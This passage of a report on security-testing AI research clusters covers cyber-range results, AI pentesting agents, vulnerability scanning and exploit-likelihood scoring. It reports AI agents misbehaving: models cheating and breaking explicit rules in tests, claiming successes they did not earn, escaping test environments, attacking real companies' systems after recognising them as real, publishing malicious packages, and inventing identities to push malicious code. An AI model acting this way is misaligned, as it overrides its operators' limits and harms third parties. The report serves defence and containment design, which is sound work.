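A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no credentials. According to the news site The Decoder, it has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and move laterally. The security company SpecterOps helped to design and build AISI's ranges. It claims on a sales page, *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*, that its scenarios come from attack paths in real client networks.

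No model had completed the range before April 2026. The table shows how often the models that AISI tested that year reached the end.

| Model | Complete runs | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | TechInformed |

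The first two rows come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Even the failed runs got far, with Mythos Preview completing 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completing 16. The next two rows come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. Digital Watch reported an earlier count of 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Kimi K3 result, from a joint test with AISI's American counterpart, matters because anyone can download the model. An intruder can use it without a company watching, and a defender can run it without sending a map of its network to another developer.

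By July, according to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the range. Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers, tested GPT-6 Astra on its own network attack simulations and reported an average success rate of 100% in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. But Astra succeeded in only 52% of the tasks that required evading detection, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

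The difference between those two scores is important because the network in The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and the agent loses nothing by setting off an alarm. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* confirmed in July that this was still the case. AISI said it could not tell from the range whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

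The purpose of a penetration test is to find paths, so the defenders usually know about it and let it proceed. A noisy but thorough agent can therefore do the job well, but it would be a poor choice for a red-team exercise, where stealth matters.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from defended networks. It tested six AI systems on eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, including build systems, internal wikis and AI applications. Some of the networks had decoy machines, antivirus software or a monitor that reacted to suspicious behaviour. GPT-5.5, the best of the six, solved 31.7% of the tasks that begin after the first break-in. With concrete hints, it solved 46.3%. The agents sometimes altered their attacks to get past a machine's defences, but they also walked into decoys and left warning signs, and their results varied considerably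 between runs. The study dates from June, so it does not cover the newest models.

### AI agents on a real research platform

AISI's test of its own platform is more relevant to AI developers than any of these ranges, because nobody had planted the flaws. AISI compared three ways of using the models. In the simplest, a coding agent read the platform's source code and listed possible weaknesses. In the second, an agent worked alone in the staging environment with a researcher's access. In the third, a security researcher directed the model and approved every action before it ran.

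Reading the code produced the most findings that the models rated high or critical, and also the most false alarms. Some of the supposed flaws were deliberate compromises, and some others were already handled elsewhere in the code. Reading the code took the least effort to start, but it took the most human time in the end because only the most experienced engineers could tell the real flaws from the false alarms.

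Both of the other methods found a serious mistake in how the platform kept its users apart. An ordinary user could combine five independent steps to reach other people's jobs and data, and the victims would not have had to do anything. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought that a routine review was unlikely to find it. One model discovered it for less than £150 in usage fees, and the whole project cost under £1,000 in fees. (AISI did not give the cost of its engineers' time, which was probably much higher.)

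AISI has fixed the flaw. The platform resembles a developer's research environment in that researchers share machines and run their own jobs, but AISI did not mention a store of model weights among the targets.

### The case for continuous testing

A human team might test once or twice a year, while an AI agent could repeat the same test after every significant change and report a new attack path on the day it appeared. The agent could also work through dozens of starting positions, including the dull ones, and retest every fix.

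The cost seems manageable. AISI put the cost of a full-length run on one of its ranges at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. One such run a day would cost about $31,000 a year, and ten a day about $310,000. These figures are a lower limit, because a real research cluster is far larger than a network of 20 machines. But they are small compared with the cost of training a model.

The British government has some experience using AI for security testing, mostly on code. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes how nine public organisations spent a month using AI models to search their published code. For £13,000 in usage fees, they found 407 weaknesses, including some that would have let outsiders run their own programs on government systems. The models could follow a weakness from one service into another, which conventional scanners cannot do. In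 *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats*, Witts (2026) quoted a director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the latest models were "democratizing pentesting and red teaming" within the government. OpenAI also plans to have agents test its systems.

### False confidence, false alarms and disruption

Frequent testing can make a developer feel safer than it is. The first version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's range in three of ten attempts. AISI had designed a path to the target, but a tester who ran the model once would have had about a 70% chance of seeing it fail to get there. If the runs were independent, three in a row would all have failed about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

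The owner does not know the agent's success rate on an unfamiliar network. Even if ten runs all fail, the agent could still succeed in up to about a quarter of its attempts, at the usual 95% confidence level. Runs of the same model probably also share blind spots, so the true uncertainty is greater than this calculation shows. Using several different models would help, as would occasionally using a human team known for unusual ideas.

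AI agents also raise false alarms. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them, and that poorly scoped runs spent money on unimportant targets. If an agent reports fifty weaknesses a day and the team can investigate only five, a real attack path may remain unchecked.

An agent can also claim a success it did not earn. The Decoder reported in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* that all five models in AISI's tests used shortcuts, workarounds or actions that the rules prohibited. An agent looking for the phrase in the stand-in checkpoint might instead find it in the testers' notes and report that it had reached the weights. Liu and colleagues' testing software checks each claimed success against evidence from the running system, and a developer should do the same.

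Agents can also disrupt work. The Anthropic agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a research cluster was doing an ordinary task and had not been told to attack anything. A testing agent deliberately tries actions that might break systems, at any hour, and could do a lot of damage before a person looked at the log. It also builds up a current list of routes to the weights and some of the credentials needed to use them, and this record needs almost as much protection as the weights.

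### Why the network has to enforce the scope

The most serious objection is that an agent may attack systems that do not belong to the developer. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs for similar behaviour. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs.

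Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Claude was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines, which Irregular provided, were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and said that neither had known about the connection until the review.

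In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, attacked the real one instead, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

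The models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility early but concluded that they were not, partly because the machines showed a date in 2026. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it recognised that they were real. Anthropic saw a possible improvement from older to newer models, but warned that these were isolated cases and not a controlled comparison. But in September, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

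Anthropic thought that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. That may be right, and a clear prompt is easy to write. But the prompt in these runs already contained one statement about the network, which was false. Explaining the scope also helps only if the model follows instructions, and the models in AISI's cheating tests broke explicit rules.

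AISI had an incident in the same month, with a different cause. It had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but he refused. The activity continued from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real harm. It is now adding detailed network controls and live monitoring to its ranges, so that containment does not depend on a model's decision to stay inside.

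When a developer tests its own cluster, the network should refuse any connection outside the agreed scope, regardless of the agent's reasoning. The testers should try the forbidden connections themselves before the agent starts. Anthropic said that such a check and live log monitoring would have helped it find its open connection sooner.

Containing the agent is harder in a lateral-movement test than in a sealed exercise. The test checks whether the cluster's internal barriers work, so the developer cannot rely on them to contain the agent. Limiting the agent's own account is not enough either, because the agent will collect other people's credentials, some of which may open systems that are out of bounds. The developer needs a separate barrier around the whole test, which the agent is not allowed to attack and has no credentials to change, and a person outside that barrier who can cut the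 connection.

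## How automated vulnerability management works and what it cannot detect

A penetration test, whether people or AI agents run it, follows a limited number of paths through a network. Checking every machine for every published flaw is a separate job, and organisations automate most of it. The job has seven stages, each depending on the output of the previous one.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
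|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory | Cloud account records, network discovery, reports from programs installed on the machines | A list of machines and containers, with their owners |
| Scanning | That list, and usually a login for each machine | The software on each machine, with version numbers |
| Matching | Version numbers and public vulnerability records | A list of possible flaws |
| Scoring | The possible flaws and their severity ratings | A ranked list |
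| Ticketing | The ranked list and the record of owners | A repair task with a person and a date attached |
| Repair | The task, and usually a newer version of the software | A changed machine |
| Rescan | The changed machine | A closed task, or a reopened one |

### How each stage fails

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs over many machines. In November 2025 its maintainer, Anyscale, fixed a flaw that let a malicious web page run commands on the computer of a developer who was using Ray locally. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), a post on Anyscale's blog, explains that every version before 2.52.0 has the flaw and that upgrading fully fixes it. Automated scanning is very well suited to flaws like this. Yet in August 2026, almost nine months after the fix, CISA added this flaw to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, its list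 of flaws that attackers have used.

An old copy of Ray can be missed at any stage. Inventories can leave it out. For example, a list of running machines won't show a copy stored in a container template until somebody starts a container from it. Saglam told users to check places they might overlook, such as lockfiles (which fix the exact version of each library a project installs), the templates used to start containers and test machines, and notebooks that have been running for months.

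A scanner that probes machines over the network detects only the programs that respond. If it can log in, it can read the list of installed packages, but it may still miss software that a researcher copied in by hand or compiled from source. Logging in also requires an account on every machine, which would be very useful to an intruder.

Matching fails when the public record is wrong or missing. It also produces false alarms, because Linux distributors often repair an old version of a program without changing its main version number. Scoring then ranks the findings, usually by a severity rating from 0 to 10. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig said in ITPro's *‘The economics of vulnerability discovery have changed’* that such a score describes roughly how bad a flaw could be in theory, not whether anyone could exploit it in a particular environment.

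Ticketing breaks down when nobody is responsible for fixing a vulnerability. A container template shared by ten teams can produce hundreds of findings, and the engineer who built it may have moved to another project. There are also better reasons for delaying repairs. Researchers freeze library versions so that they can compare results from May and August, and restarting a training job to install an update costs money.

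Even the rescan can close a task wrongly. It may detect the new version on disk while the old one is still running in memory. If a container no longer exists when the rescan runs, some systems count its flaw as fixed, although the next container started from the same image will have it again.

### Public records and the April 2026 change

Scanners depend on records that other people write. The MITRE Corporation has maintained the CVE list since 1999 with sponsorship from the US government, and authorised vendors and researchers help it assign identifiers. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, normally takes in a new entry within an hour. Analysts then "enrich" the entry with a category of weakness, a severity score if it lacks one, and a statement of the affected products and versions in a format that scanners can read.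 NIST acknowledges that these statements may have gaps.

NIST used to aim to enrich every entry, but in April 2026 it announced that it could no longer keep up (NIST, 2026). Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still could not clear a backlog that dated from early 2024.

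Since 15 April, NIST has given priority to flaws listed in CISA's KEV catalogue, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software, which broadly means software that runs with high privileges or controls access to data, networks or computing resources. Other entries stay in the database, labelled "lowest priority", with no date for enrichment. NIST moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitting organisation has supplied one.

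The volume has kept growing. According to Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, the year's total had passed 100,000 by 18 November. Even at its record 2025 pace, NIST would have enriched fewer than half of them. (ITPro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) gave a count of about 67,000 for mid-September and a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year, so either disclosures sped up sharply in the autumn or the two counts differ in method.)

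For an AI developer, the change probably matters more for obscure flaws than for well-known ones. NIST still aims to enrich a flaw within one business day after it is added to the KEV catalogue, and a job scheduler would probably qualify as critical software. A small research library that no federal agency uses might not meet any of NIST's criteria. NIST warned that these criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. It invites users to request enrichment by email, but this is only practical for someone who already suspects a problem.

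Scanners can draw on other databases, and the organisation that reports a flaw sometimes lists the affected versions itself. These sources also have problems, and the most common complaints are about slow, conflicting and missing entries, according to Rants of Deranged Squirrel's *VDB Woes* (2026), a blog series on the difficulty of running vulnerability databases. Eylam Milner, whose company Echo assigns CVE numbers, told ITPro that some flaws receive a number almost immediately while others wait weeks or months. A developer whose scanner reports no flaws in a library therefore needs to know which databases the scanner checked, and how recently.

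Edwards (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization* that NIST asked in August for advice on modernising its database, including where automation could relieve bottlenecks and which tasks still need a person. CISA has also proposed measures to improve CVE records, but without deadlines.

### Weaknesses that version matching misses

Much of what helps an intruder cross a research cluster has no CVE entry for a scanner to match.

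If a researcher uses the same password for a test database and an administrator's console, anyone who reads it on the database machine can open the console. Both programs are up to date and work as their makers intended, so the scanner reports nothing. For the same reason, it misses an evaluation account that can read every checkpoint but needs only the latest, and a storage folder that someone opened to the whole company to help a colleague and forgot to close.

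Trust between services is even harder to detect. If a build system accepts any request from inside the cluster, it will accept one from a notebook running there. A scanner that examines the notebook and the build system separately will find nothing wrong with either, because the weakness is in the connection between them.

Public vulnerability databases rarely have entries for in-house code, and none could have listed the five-step path that AISI found through its own research platform. A machine with a zero-day vulnerability can pass every scan until the vendor learns of the flaw.

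Scheduled scans can miss short-lived containers. A vulnerable library may appear in a hundred brief jobs a day and never be present when the nightly scan runs. Scanning the container image before any container starts catches libraries built into the image, but not those a researcher installs after her notebook has started.

### The disputed flaw in Ray

Scanners can miss a serious vulnerability even when it has a public CVE entry. In late 2023, security researchers reported five vulnerabilities in Ray, and Anyscale fixed four of them. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was that Ray did not require a login to submit a job, so anyone who could connect to the job interface could run programs on the cluster.

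Anyscale denied that this was a vulnerability, or even a bug. In its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), the company argued that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so users have to keep untrusted machines away from the cluster. It feared that a login would give users a false sense of security, but promised to add one later as an extra layer of protection.

The CVE programme marked the entry "disputed", a label that does not indicate which side is right. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reported that many scanners ignored disputed entries and that Google's Open Source Vulnerabilities database (OSV) did not contain this one, although the flaw had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Oligo sells software that monitors running programs, so it has a commercial interest in pointing out scanners' shortcomings, but anyone could easily check that the entry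 was missing from OSV.

Attackers had meanwhile found the open clusters. MITRE's *ShadowRay* dates the first campaign from September 2023 to March 2024, so it may have begun before the flaw became public. The intruders mainly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo also found database passwords, private keys, cloud access and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face and Slack accounts on the compromised servers. These credentials would have let an intruder move on to other systems. Oligo warned that attackers could have stolen or altered models. Anyscale said at the time that it had received no reports of exploitation, according to TechTarget.

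A different group began a larger campaign, which Oligo discovered in November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes mining software that spread by itself from one exposed cluster to another, using Ray's own features for distributing work. The attackers kept their processor use to about 60% to avoid notice. By then, more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand during the first campaign. Only some of the 230,000 were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised, and others were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

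By 2025, the main databases listed the flaw, so scanners could report it. But scanners could not recommend a version to install, because no version fixed the flaw. The databases also differed on which versions were affected. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), generated from the CVE list, lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. GitHub's record of the same flaw, available as OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), covers every release up to 2.49.2. A scanner would flag a cluster running version 2.40.0 if it used GitHub's record, but not if it used the other.

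Neither record covers version 2.52.0, in which Anyscale introduced the promised login, which is off unless an administrator turns it on. The security company VulnCheck issued a separate CVE for this default on the day of the release and withdrew it within a week. NIST's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that the CVE programme had decided the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model. In August 2026, the login was still optional, though Saglam wrote that Anyscale was working to make it the default.

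A version scanner will give the same result for two clusters running the same version of Ray, even if one has a login and tight network rules and the other is open to every machine nearby.

Following Anyscale's advice to keep clusters off the internet would have stopped the miners, but it does much less against an intruder who has already taken over a notebook on the same network. Saglam acknowledged that every machine and service inside the boundary is in effect authorised to submit work to the cluster, and recommended drawing the boundary as tightly as possible. In a test that assumes a breach, an unprotected job interface inside the boundary is an obvious next target, even if Anyscale is right that it is not a bug.

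### How often intruders use these weaknesses

Authorised tests and real breaches show rather different patterns in how attackers get in. CISA (2024) analysed 143 assessments from the 2023 financial year (145 according to its *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024)), in which its teams tested organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors. Valid accounts were the most common way in and were used in 41% of successful attacks, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Valid Credentials Most Common Initial Access Vector in Cyberattacks on Critical Infrastructure*. The term covers default or stolen administrator accounts and former employees' accounts that nobody had removed (The Record), and installing every available update would have fixed none of these problems.

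Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries (Security Point Break, 2026). The breaches took place between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of cases, up from 20% a year earlier, while credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) noted that stolen credentials were no longer the most common way in, for the first time in the report's 19 years. Credential abuse fell partly because Verizon now counts pretexting, in which an attacker deceives someone with an invented story, as a separate category.

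On this evidence, unpatched software does matter, but both figures describe how attackers first get in, before any lateral movement. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* cites a more relevant figure from the same Verizon data. Credential abuse occurred somewhere in the attack chain in 39% of breaches, three times the share that began with it. Credentials evidently become more useful to attackers once they are inside.

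Testers' habits may also explain some of the difference between tests and breaches. A tester who must not crash a live system has good reason to prefer a password to an exploit, which would raise CISA's figure. Verizon's 31% includes zero-days, which scanning for known flaws would not have found. Neither organisation specifically studied AI research clusters, where shared accounts and in-house code are unusually common, so the percentages may not apply there.

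### The case for automation

Verizon called vulnerability management "an incredibly important risk mitigation process" that virtually every organisation needs, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). The main argument for automating it is coverage, because a penetration tester with two weeks might look closely at a few dozen machines, while a scanner can check ten thousand every night at almost no extra cost. Repeating the scan also covers machines started since the previous one, including any built from last year's template.

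An inventory also speeds up the response to a new vulnerability. When CISA listed the Ray flaw on 17 August 2026, it gave US federal agencies three days to deal with it. An organization with a good inventory could have found every copy of Ray older than 2.52.0 with one search. Without one, it would have had to email every research team, and the notebooks people had forgotten about would probably have stayed vulnerable.

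Opportunistic attackers also use known flaws. A criminal can search the whole internet for one outdated program without studying any particular victim, and an organisation that has updated the program will not appear in the results. The Equifax thieves got in through a known flaw. Fixing known flaws is most of the defence against the two weakest of RAND's attacker groups. It also saves testers time they would otherwise spend on missing updates, so they can look for the paths that only a person or a capable agent would find.

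### Tools for configuration and identity

According to CIS, Verizon recommends a software inventory and continuous vulnerability management to address exploited vulnerabilities, and secure configuration, account management and access control to address credential abuse. Vendors sell automated tools for both sets of controls.

Configuration checkers compare a system's settings with a set of rules, such as "no storage folder is public". They would suit the disputed Ray flaw much better than a version scanner, because they can check whether the login is on and who can connect. Lumelsky and Elbaz recommended an open-source tool that checks Ray clusters for accidental exposure. However, a checker applies only the rules that somebody has written, and there may be hundreds for a widely used cloud service but none for an evaluation service that three researchers built last month. Most rules also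 test one setting at a time, so several settings that each look acceptable will pass even if they combine to open a path for an attacker.

Secret scanners search code and files for passwords and keys. They find keys with a recognisable format fairly reliably, but a password that looks like an ordinary word is much harder to detect. They also cannot usually determine which systems a password opens, so they will not detect that two administrators' accounts share the same password.

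Runtime monitors, such as Oligo's, watch what programs do as they run. They can catch an attacker exploiting a zero-day or a disputed flaw, and they can cover short-lived containers if they are built into the template. But they detect an attack only after it has begun, and they take processing time from machines that researchers want to run at full speed.

Identity tools compare each account's permissions with its activity over recent months and suggest removing the permissions that nobody has used. This works well for the forgotten access of a researcher who has changed teams. It does not help with the evaluation account that can read the weight store, because that account needs its access to read new checkpoints every day. An intruder who steals its credential can use the same access to copy the weights.

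## Ranking vulnerabilities by how likely they are to be exploited

Even a complete scan would leave a team with more flaws than it can repair in a week. TechSpot (2026) reported that each release of the Linux kernel, the program that controls a Linux machine and keeps its users apart, used to fix about 500 CVEs and now fixes nearly 2,000, because AI systems find so many bugs. Most research clusters run Linux, so their owners face all of these flaws and have to decide where to start.

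Five public methods can help them, but each one measures something different.

| Method | What it gives a defender | Who supplies the answer |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | A severity score from 0 to 10 | Usually the organisation that publishes the CVE, sometimes NIST |
| EPSS | The chance that somebody, somewhere, will observe exploitation in the next 30 days | Empirical Security, a company that trains the model |
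| KEV | Confirmation that attackers have already used the flaw | CISA |
| SSVC | A recommended action, reached through a decision tree | The defender, with some answers from CISA |
| LEV | The chance that attackers have already used the flaw | Anyone who has the flaw's past EPSS scores |

### Severity

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is an open standard from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw and records the answers as a string of abbreviations called a vector. The Linux project gave CVE-2026-53362, a kernel flaw it published in July 2026, a vector that begins AV:L/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N.

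These first four answers describe how easy the attack is. The attack vector (AV) is local, so the attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine. The attack complexity (AC) is low, an ordinary account provides enough privileges (PR), and no other user has to do anything (UI). The next entry, S:U, means that the scope is unchanged, with the damage staying under the same security authority, here the kernel. The vector ends with C:H/I:H/A:H, which rates the possible harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high. The official record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026), gives a reason for each answer. For example, the attack is local because packets arriving over the network never pass through the faulty code.

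The standard turns each answer into a number. A "high" harm counts as 0.56, and the three harms combine into an impact score:

6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) ≈ 5.87

The four answers about ease produce an exploitability score, in which the first factor, 0.55, stands for "local":

8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 1.83

The total is 7.71, and the standard always rounds up, so the flaw scores 7.8. If the same flaw could be exploited over a network, 0.85 would replace 0.55. The exploitability score would then be 2.84 and the total 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8.

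A local flaw scores one point less than an otherwise identical network flaw. The lower score is reasonable for a laptop with one user, since an attacker has to get onto it first. But a research node runs other people's packages and programs written by models, so untrusted code there already has the local access that the lower score treats as an obstacle.

The base score also does not reflect whether anyone is attacking the flaw. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) cites research that found CVSS scores inconsistent and a poor guide to exploitation in practice.

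### Predicted exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely a vulnerability is to be exploited, regardless of its severity. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the EPSS model uses about 1,400 signals, updated daily, from exploit databases, threat reports, public demonstration code and similar sources. The model is a large set of small decision trees, trained one after another so that each corrects some of the errors of the trees before it.

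Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced the current version, released on 15 June 2026, which scores more than 318,000 CVEs. The company measured how well the model ranks exploited flaws above the rest, on a scale where a random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. Version 5 scored 0.633, while version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data. The company also improved the model's calibration, which means that about one in ten flaws scored at 10% should be exploited. Empirical Security's *EPSS Models* confirms that the company generates the scores FIRST distributes, so these figures are its assessment of its own work.

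The company's case against ranking by severity alone doesn't depend on those figures. Fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or higher would mean fixing more than half of all published CVEs, but attackers use only a small fraction of them.

### Evidence of past exploitation

A listing in CISA's KEV catalogue is much stronger evidence than a prediction, because CISA requires evidence of attacks on real targets. But the catalogue is short. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* counted 1,513 entries, compared with 4,599 in a list by the security company VulnCheck, which draws on more sources. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reported evidence of exploitation for about 12,000 flaws every month. The three counts probably use different standards of proof, since a sensor can record an attempted attack without showing that it worked. Even so, attackers clearly use many flaws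 that CISA has not listed. Listings can also come late. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws*, reported that in August 2026 CISA added a flaw in the file-sharing program ownCloud whose CVE number dates from 2023.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. In CISA's version, analysts assess whether exploitation is absent, demonstrated in public code or active, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and whether success would give partial or total control. CISA publishes its assessments of these three factors in many CVE records. Only the organisation can assess the fourth, how much the affected system matters to its mission and to public well-being, so two companies with the same flaw can properly reach different decisions. Together, the four assessments lead to one of four actions,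 from routine tracking to acting immediately.

SSVC requires human judgement, so it is slow to apply to thousands of flaws. *FORGE* (2026), a study of automated exploitation, cites research in which language models tried to make these judgements. The models consistently overestimated the danger and agreed poorly with experts.

Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV) is a metric that Peter Mell of NIST and Jonathan Spring of CISA proposed in 2025. It uses old EPSS scores to estimate whether attackers have already exploited a flaw, even if nobody has listed it. The calculation divides the time since the flaw's first score into 30-day periods:

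LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁w₁) × (1 − p₂w₂) × … × (1 − pₙwₙ)

Here *p* is the EPSS score at the start of a period, and *w* is the fraction of the period that has passed, which is 1 for a complete period. Each bracket is the chance that nobody exploited the flaw during that period, and multiplying the brackets gives the chance that nobody has exploited it so far. A flaw that stayed at 1% for twelve full periods would have a LEV of about 11% (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.114). Mell and Spring said they needed industry's help to measure how well LEV performs. Any error in the EPSS scores carries over into LEV.

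### Tests of the rankings

Researchers usually judge a ranking by its coverage and its efficiency. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the ranking selects for repair. Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. Repairing every flaw gives perfect coverage but very poor efficiency.

Many tests use today's scores to predict exploitation that had already influenced those scores. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) avoided this by reconstructing what a defender could have seen 30 days after the NVD published each CVE. They assumed the defender had time to fix 5% of the flaws, then counted how many of the flaws CISA added to KEV during the next 180 days were in that 5%.

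| CVEs published | Later added to KEV | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

EPSS did far better in the first group but missed 24 of the 40 flaws. The second group is too small to show which method is better, and a different way of breaking ties could have reversed the order.

Tied scores are a serious practical problem with CVSS. The 2025 repair list had 1,919 places, and 1,678 of them went to flaws that all scored 9.8, so the tie-breaking rule determined which of those flaws made the list. Martinuz and Ceravolo calculated that even the luckiest choice among tied flaws would have caught only 9 of the 40. CVSS also relied heavily on scores from organisations other than NIST. Without them, it would have caught one flaw in the first group and none in the second. This reliance is worrying now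 that NIST no longer routinely adds its own score.

Even for EPSS, only 16 of the 1,919 listed flaws were added to KEV, or about one in 120. The true efficiency was probably higher, because attackers may have exploited some of the others without CISA listing them.

The choice of which vulnerabilities to count as exploited can greatly change the results. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) measured an efficiency of 0.5% for CVSS and 4.9% for EPSS, while the earlier research it used for comparison had found 3.9% and 45.5%. KEV did much better in the 2025 study, with an efficiency of 74.3% and a coverage of 86.7%. But the study took its exploited vulnerabilities from vendors' reports, and the paper states that this dataset might contain more of the kind of vulnerability that CISA lists, so KEV's coverage is probably overstated. The study also found that combining the methods improved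 efficiency while keeping coverage high.

The methods often give conflicting rankings. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes an analysis of roughly 132,000 CVSS-scored flaws and 270,000 EPSS records that found no clear correlation between severity and the likelihood of exploitation. It also describes a comparison of 600 flaws from Microsoft's monthly updates between April and July 2024, in which CVSS, SSVC and Microsoft's own index put too many flaws in the high-priority categories, while EPSS flagged very few. The rankings conflicted even for flaws of the same type.

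Some disagreement is to be expected, because a flaw can be very damaging and still attract no attackers. A more troubling finding is that EPSS scores were often low when CISA added a flaw to KEV, its catalog of flaws known to be exploited. *FORGE* cites two studies that found this, one of which also found that some flaws had no score at all.

### Five thousand small chances

It is easy to dismiss a flaw with an EPSS score of 0.001, or one in a thousand. Suppose, however, that a cluster has 5,000 such flaws. For any one of them, the chance that nobody exploits it in the next 30 days is 0.999. If the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one being exploited is:

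1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

That is about 99%. On average, attackers would use five of the 5,000, and the scores give no clue which five.

The flaws are not fully independent, though. An attacker who learns how to exploit one kernel bug can often adapt the technique to similar bugs, and a criminal group that buys a toolkit gets all its exploits at once. Exploitation therefore tends to come in clusters. As an extreme case, suppose the 5,000 flaws formed 100 groups of 50, and attackers used either every flaw in a group or none. An average of five flaws would still be exploited, but the chance of any exploitation would fall to about 10% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). Real flaws lie somewhere between this case and full independence, and EPSS scores don't contain enough information to work out where.

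The scores also estimate the chance that a flaw will be exploited anywhere in the world, so an attack on a hospital in another country counts even if nothing happens to the cluster. To estimate the cluster's risk, its owner would need to know how often attackers who use one of the 5,000 flaws elsewhere also use it against this network. If that happened once in every thousand cases, the monthly risk would be about 0.5%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and a company with valuable model weights might attract far more attention from attackers.

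The worldwide figure may instead be too low for an intruder who is already inside. Internet sensors are good at recording mass attacks on exposed servers, but they are unlikely to record one person using a local kernel flaw on a company's private machine. Once the intruder has a foothold, the risk depends mainly on which flaws that machine has and whether the intruder can exploit them.

### CVE-2026-53362

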